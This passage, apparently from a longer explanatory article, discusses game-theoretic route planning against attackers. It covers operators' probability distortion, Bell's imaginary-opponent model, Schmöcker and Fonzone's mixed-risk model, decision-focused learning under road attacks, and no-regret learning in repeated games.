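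If only the operator distorts probabilities, the expected time can be 21.5% higher than when both players are rational. Against the same attack plan, an operator who calculated correctly would take 30.3% less time than one who distorts probabilities. Loss aversion has a different effect here than in the 2017 game. As the loss-aversion multiplier rises from 1 to 5, the excess over the rational case falls from 4.1% to 1.3%.

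These results come from two small networks, and Sanjab and colleagues chose the psychological parameters instead of measuring them in real operators or attackers. The 2019 study's method of searching for the attacker's mixed plan also doesn't guarantee finding the best one. The simulations show that misjudgement can delay deliveries, but the percentages are not estimates for real deliveries. An operator who lets software minimise the expected time avoids the problem, unless the people who set the software's goals build in their own distortions.

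### An enemy who may not exist

In Bell's model, freight carriers play against an imaginary opponent as a precaution. Their mixed strategy limits their expected cost whatever the true probability of an incident on each road.

Schmöcker and Fonzone (2015), in *Decision Principles for Routing Strategies*, distinguish games against an attacking "demon" from games against nature. Against nature, a driver who knows how often snow closes each road should take the one with the lowest expected time every day. The two authors argue that a traveller who has no information and fears only the worst is unrealistic in most circumstances, and they suspect that this is one reason few planners use game-theoretic routing.

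In the two-route example, choosing a route by coin toss gives an average trip of 11 minutes when nobody attacks, one minute more than always taking A. If a well-informed attacker is active on a share θ of days, the coin toss averages 11 + 5θ minutes and always taking A averages 10 + 10θ, so the coin toss is faster on average only if the attacker is active on more than 20% of days.

Schmöcker and Fonzone propose a model between the two extremes. Each road has a fixed risk z<sub>e</sub>, which doesn't depend on the traveller, and a feared attack probability q<sub>e</sub>. The expected cost is

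$$\sum_e x_e\left(c_e+d_e\,(z_e+q_e-z_e q_e)\right),$$

with x<sub>e</sub>, c<sub>e</sub> and d<sub>e</sub> as before. The traveller limits the total number of feared attacks and can also cap q<sub>e</sub> according to how often the road is used. With no feared attacks, this is ordinary planning with known risks. With one attack, no cap and no fixed risk, it is Bell's game.

They test it on a network with 12 roads and six routes, using made-up costs. The shortest route costs 21 normally and 71 if its worst road fails. Bell's mix of routes has a worst expected cost of 43.6, compared with 60 for the best fixed route. By their reported probabilities, the mix costs about 24.7 on average when nothing goes wrong, about 18% more than the shortest route. Bell's mix is also the solution for a wide range of caps on q<sub>e</sub>, as long as the traveller fears only one attack. It can be far from the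 solution if the opponent can attack every road.

Schmöcker and Fonzone recount a similar dispute among anthropologists about a fishing village in Jamaica. In 1960, Davenport reported that the fishermen divided their effort between fishing grounds in a way close to the optimal strategy for a game against the sea currents. Critics replied that currents don't react to fishermen, so the fishermen should always use whichever method earns most on average. A defender of Davenport pointed out that the frequencies of the currents might change. A fisherman who has to feed a family every week may also prefer a steady income to a higher average.

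### Travel times learned from data

A route planner may know too little about the roads as well as the attacker. Hartmann and Naghizadeh study a planner who predicts travel costs with a machine-learning model. The planner sees the attack before choosing a route, as in other shortest-path interdiction problems. The attacker knows both the true and the predicted costs.

Developers can train a model to predict each cost accurately or to produce good route choices, which is called decision-focused learning. Decision-focused learning often works better when there is no attacker, but it can leave large prediction errors that don't affect the choice of route. Suppose road A really takes 10 minutes and road B takes 12, but the model predicts 10 and 30. The planner picks the faster road, so the decision-focused training error is zero. But if the attacker adds 10 minutes to A, the planner still chooses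 A and takes 20 minutes instead of 12.

The remedy is to include attacked networks in the training. On a grid of 25 junctions with hard-to-predict costs and five attacked edges, the extra route cost was about 13 percentage points higher with ordinary decision-focused learning than with plain prediction. Compared with plain prediction, it was about 3 points lower with training on random attacks and about 6 points lower with training on the worst attacks.

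On a road map of Anaheim, California, plain prediction beat all the other methods under attack in the simpler of two settings, including those trained on attacks. In the harder setting, ordinary decision-focused learning beat plain prediction by about 100 points, and training on the worst attacks added another 50. The map was real but the edge weights were synthetic, so the remedy's advantage on real traffic data is still uncertain.

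Prediction errors can matter less when the attack is hidden. In the two-route example, a planner who believes B takes 15 minutes would still toss a coin, because the difference in travel time between the roads is smaller than the delay from an attack. A planner who believes it takes 30 minutes would always take A, and an attacker who knew this would always attack A, making every trip last 20 minutes.

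### Meeting every day

If the same two sides meet every day and nothing carries over, each can repeat its equilibrium mix and keep its guarantee. A limited attacker stock links the days. With 50 units for 100 days, the attacker can be active on only half of them, and the average trip in the example is about 13.5 minutes.

Repetition also lets both sides learn. An operator's regret is the difference between their average time so far and the average time of the best single route in hindsight, against the same attacks. A no-regret learning rule brings this difference towards zero, or below, over time, whatever the opponent does. James Hannan proved in 1957 that such rules exist. In one common version, the operator gives every route a weight and chooses each day's route with probability proportional to these weights. Each evening the operator multiplies each route's weight by e<sup>−ηT</sup>,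 where T is the time that route would have taken that day and η is a small positive number.

With N routes, D days and times that vary within a range of M minutes, a good choice of η keeps the expected regret to at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2D}}.$$

In the two-route example M is 12, so after 250 working days the regret is at most 0.45 minutes a trip. Against any mix of attacks, some route takes no longer on average than the value of the game, 16 minutes. The operator therefore averages at most 16.45 minutes, even against an attacker who adapts. If the attacker covers B every day out of habit, the best route in hindsight is A, and the operator averages at most 10.45 minutes, compared with 16 for the coin toss.

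If both sides use no-regret rules in a zero-sum game, their average time approaches the value. Their averaged plans also approach an equilibrium, because the longest time an attacker could force against the operator's averaged plan exceeds the value by at most the sum of the two regrets. The daily choices may still cycle, as the couriers' and attackers' choices did in Edinburgh.

The guarantee requires the operator to find out each evening where the attacker was, even if they didn't meet. Learning is slower without this information, and it is also slow when there are many routes. With the 61 million billion tours of 20 places and times within a range of 100 minutes, the formula still allows a regret of 28 minutes after 250 days. A rule that uses the fact that delays add up along a tour can do better, since it can learn about roads instead of whole tours.

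No-regret learning also converges to equilibrium in games that are strategically equivalent to zero-sum ones. Regret compares a player's options against the same choices by the opponent, so any part of the payoff that depends only on the opponent cancels out. With an attack cost of six minutes, two no-regret learners would therefore average 12 minutes per trip. A patient operator could lower the average to about 10.8 minutes by keeping to A on just under 60% of days until the attacker notices that attacks aren't worthwhile. A no-regret rule loses this advantage because it shifts towards A as soon as the attacker stops attacking, and the attacks then resume.
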